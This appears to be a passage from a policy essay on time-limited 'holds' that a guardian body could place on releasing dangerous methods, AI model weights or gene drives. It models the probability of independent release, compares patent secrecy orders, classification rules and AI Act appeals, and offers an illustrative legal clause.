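A guardian could likewise base the length of a hold on how soon others are likely to release the same thing. Suppose an independent release is equally likely at any moment and takes m months on average. The chance that a hold of t months runs its course before anyone else releases is

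e^(−t/m)

If m is 12 and the hold lasts 6 months, the probability that nobody else publishes during the hold is e^(−0.5), or 0.61. In the other 39% of cases, somebody else publishes first and the rest of the hold achieves nothing. On average, the hold delays the first release by 4.7 months.

| Length of hold | Chance that it runs its course | Average delay gained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.78 | 2.7 months |
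| 6 months | 0.61 | 4.7 months |
| 12 months | 0.37 | 7.6 months |
| 24 months | 0.14 | 10.4 months |
| Permanent bar | 0 | 12 months |

The permanent bar delays release by only 12 months on average, because somebody else eventually releases the same thing. A 24-month hold achieves most of that delay. The results depend heavily on how many others are beyond the guardian's reach. If five laboratories each take 12 months on average, the first will release after about 2.4 months on average, and there is only an 8% chance that none of them will release before a six-month hold ends.

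The calculation does not show when to stop renewing a hold. If an independent release is equally likely at any moment, six months without one changes nothing, and a second hold is worth as much as the first. In practice the guardian will not know the average wait for an independent release. Suppose it is equally likely to be 3 months or 21. The first six-month hold then has a 44% chance of lasting its full term without an independent release, but the second has a 66% chance, because something that nobody else has found in six months is probably hard to find. A guardian can therefore have good reason to grow more confident with each renewal, which makes it difficult for outsiders to distinguish a careful renewal from a habitual one.

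### Holds that rarely end

The US Patent and Trademark Office already runs a system of renewable holds. If a government agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the office must order that the patent application be kept secret. According to the USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025), each secrecy order lasts one year, and the agency can renew it for up to a year at a time by giving notice that the national interest still requires it.

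Few of these orders end. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a table of patent office figures, shows 6,471 orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024. Officials rescinded 40 that year and 81 over five years, or about 0.27% of existing orders each year. At that rate, half of today's orders would still be in force in about 250 years. Each year's total equals the previous total plus new orders minus rescissions, so orders seem to have ended only by being rescinded.

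This is fairly strong evidence that an expiry date alone does not end a hold. It is weaker evidence that the orders are unjustified, because some of the inventions may still be dangerous and outsiders cannot see them. The rate of rescission also varies. FAS reports that officials rescinded 77 orders in the 2018 fiscal year, about 1.3% of those in force at the start of the year. But an invention can become obsolete within a few decades, so it is hard to believe that so few had become harmless.

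Renewal is easy because an agency only has to give notice. An inventor can petition to end the order, but the patent office forwards the petition to the responsible defence agency, which decides it. The office expects about five such petitions a year. A guardian's clause could instead require the guardian to prove each condition again to someone else at every renewal.

The Code of Federal Regulations is stricter about classified documents. Officials first look for a release date within ten years. If they can't find one, they normally choose ten years, and the maximum is 25. Information that would reveal the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, or identify a secret human source, can stay classified for up to 75 years. If nobody extends the period, the information is declassified automatically. This prevents officials from keeping a secret merely because they have forgotten it,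 but an oversight could also release a weapon design. The longer limit for a few dangerous subjects reduces that risk.

The directive on modified organisms limits consent to sell an organism to ten years, and regulators have to look at the evidence again before renewing it. This is useful for a crop that farmers buy as new seed every year, but it would do nothing about a gene drive that had already spread or a file that people had already downloaded.

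### Who hears an appeal

People with authorised access to classified information may challenge its status. The agency has to answer in writing within 60 days or say when it will answer. If it has not responded after 120 days, the challenger can appeal to an interagency panel. Agencies may not punish people for challenges made in good faith. The information stays secret in the meantime, since releasing it early would make the appeal pointless. The procedure is open only to people who already have access, so a historian who suspects that a file is harmless has to use a different procedure.

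The AI Act places review further outside the authority that made the decision. Before fining a provider, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and let the provider respond. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine, and *Recital 169*, published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, confirms that the Court can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act.

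An outside court keeps the guardian from judging its own mistakes. But a secret can also leak from the court, and a developer with expensive lawyers could wear the guardian down with appeals. A deadline helps reduce delay, if the hold stays in place until the court rules.

### A sample clause

The following text is only an illustration of how these parts might fit together.

> **Illustration**
>
> 1. The guardian may hold the release of a working method, a tool or a self-copying thing if it shows that:
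>    - nobody could reasonably recover every copy;
>    - the release would make mass deaths, or lasting damage as grave, much easier than they were two years earlier; and
>    - the hold would substantially reduce that danger.
> 2. Anyone who wants to release a self-copying thing must show that people could remove its copies faster than they appear. If they cannot show this, the guardian need not prove that recovery is impossible.
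> 3. A hold covers only the dangerous part and ends after six months. To renew it, the guardian must prove its case again to an independent court, with stronger evidence each time.
> 4. The author may appeal to the same court at any time. The court must rule within 60 days, and may rule on a hold that has ended. The hold continues during an appeal, but not past its expiry date.
> 5. The guardian may not hold an argument because of what it might persuade people to believe, or hold anything to hide its own mistakes.

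Suppose a laboratory writes a paper with a working method for making a dangerous virus spread more easily. Nobody could recall the method once it was published. The guardian would still have to show that publication made mass deaths much easier, and this argument might fail, as it did when the American biosecurity board reconsidered the H5N1 papers. If the evidence was strong enough, the guardian could withhold the method for six months but let the conclusions appear. Vaccine researchers could have the details in the meantime. However, news that the experiment works could lead another laboratory to publish the method sooner.

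A weights file also cannot be recovered once it is released, so the decision depends on how dangerous the model is and how soon a similar one will appear. If rivals beyond the guardian's reach will publish a similar model after four months on average, a six-month hold has a 22% chance of ending before they do. It delays access by about three months on average, which may be long enough to repair software but not to develop a vaccine. The clause would allow most open models, but it could block the first one able to guide a beginner through making a weapon if developers elsewhere were far behind or the guardian could bind them too.

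A threshold gene drive, which is designed to stay local, is easier to approve. Its makers could test it in cages, keep enough unmodified animals to reverse the change, and then try it on an isolated island. These results might satisfy paragraph 2, although only a release could fully prove that the change can be reversed. The clause is harder to apply to an unconfined drive. Even if its makers failed the removal test, the guardian would have to show grave harm, and people may disagree about whether wiping out a mosquito species is comparable to mass deaths. Drafters who wanted to protect wild species would have to list damage to them separately.

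The guardian could not hold a philosophical argument, even one for ending the reflection early, because an argument is not a working method and paragraph 5 rules out persuasiveness as a reason for a hold. This accepts the risk that people will be persuaded of something terrible. An author might also try to protect instructions for a weapon by including them in such an argument. The White House order directs officials to put a small secret portion of a document in a separate addendum whenever practicable, so that the rest can circulate. Under paragraph 3, the guardian would similarly hold the instructions and let the argument be published.
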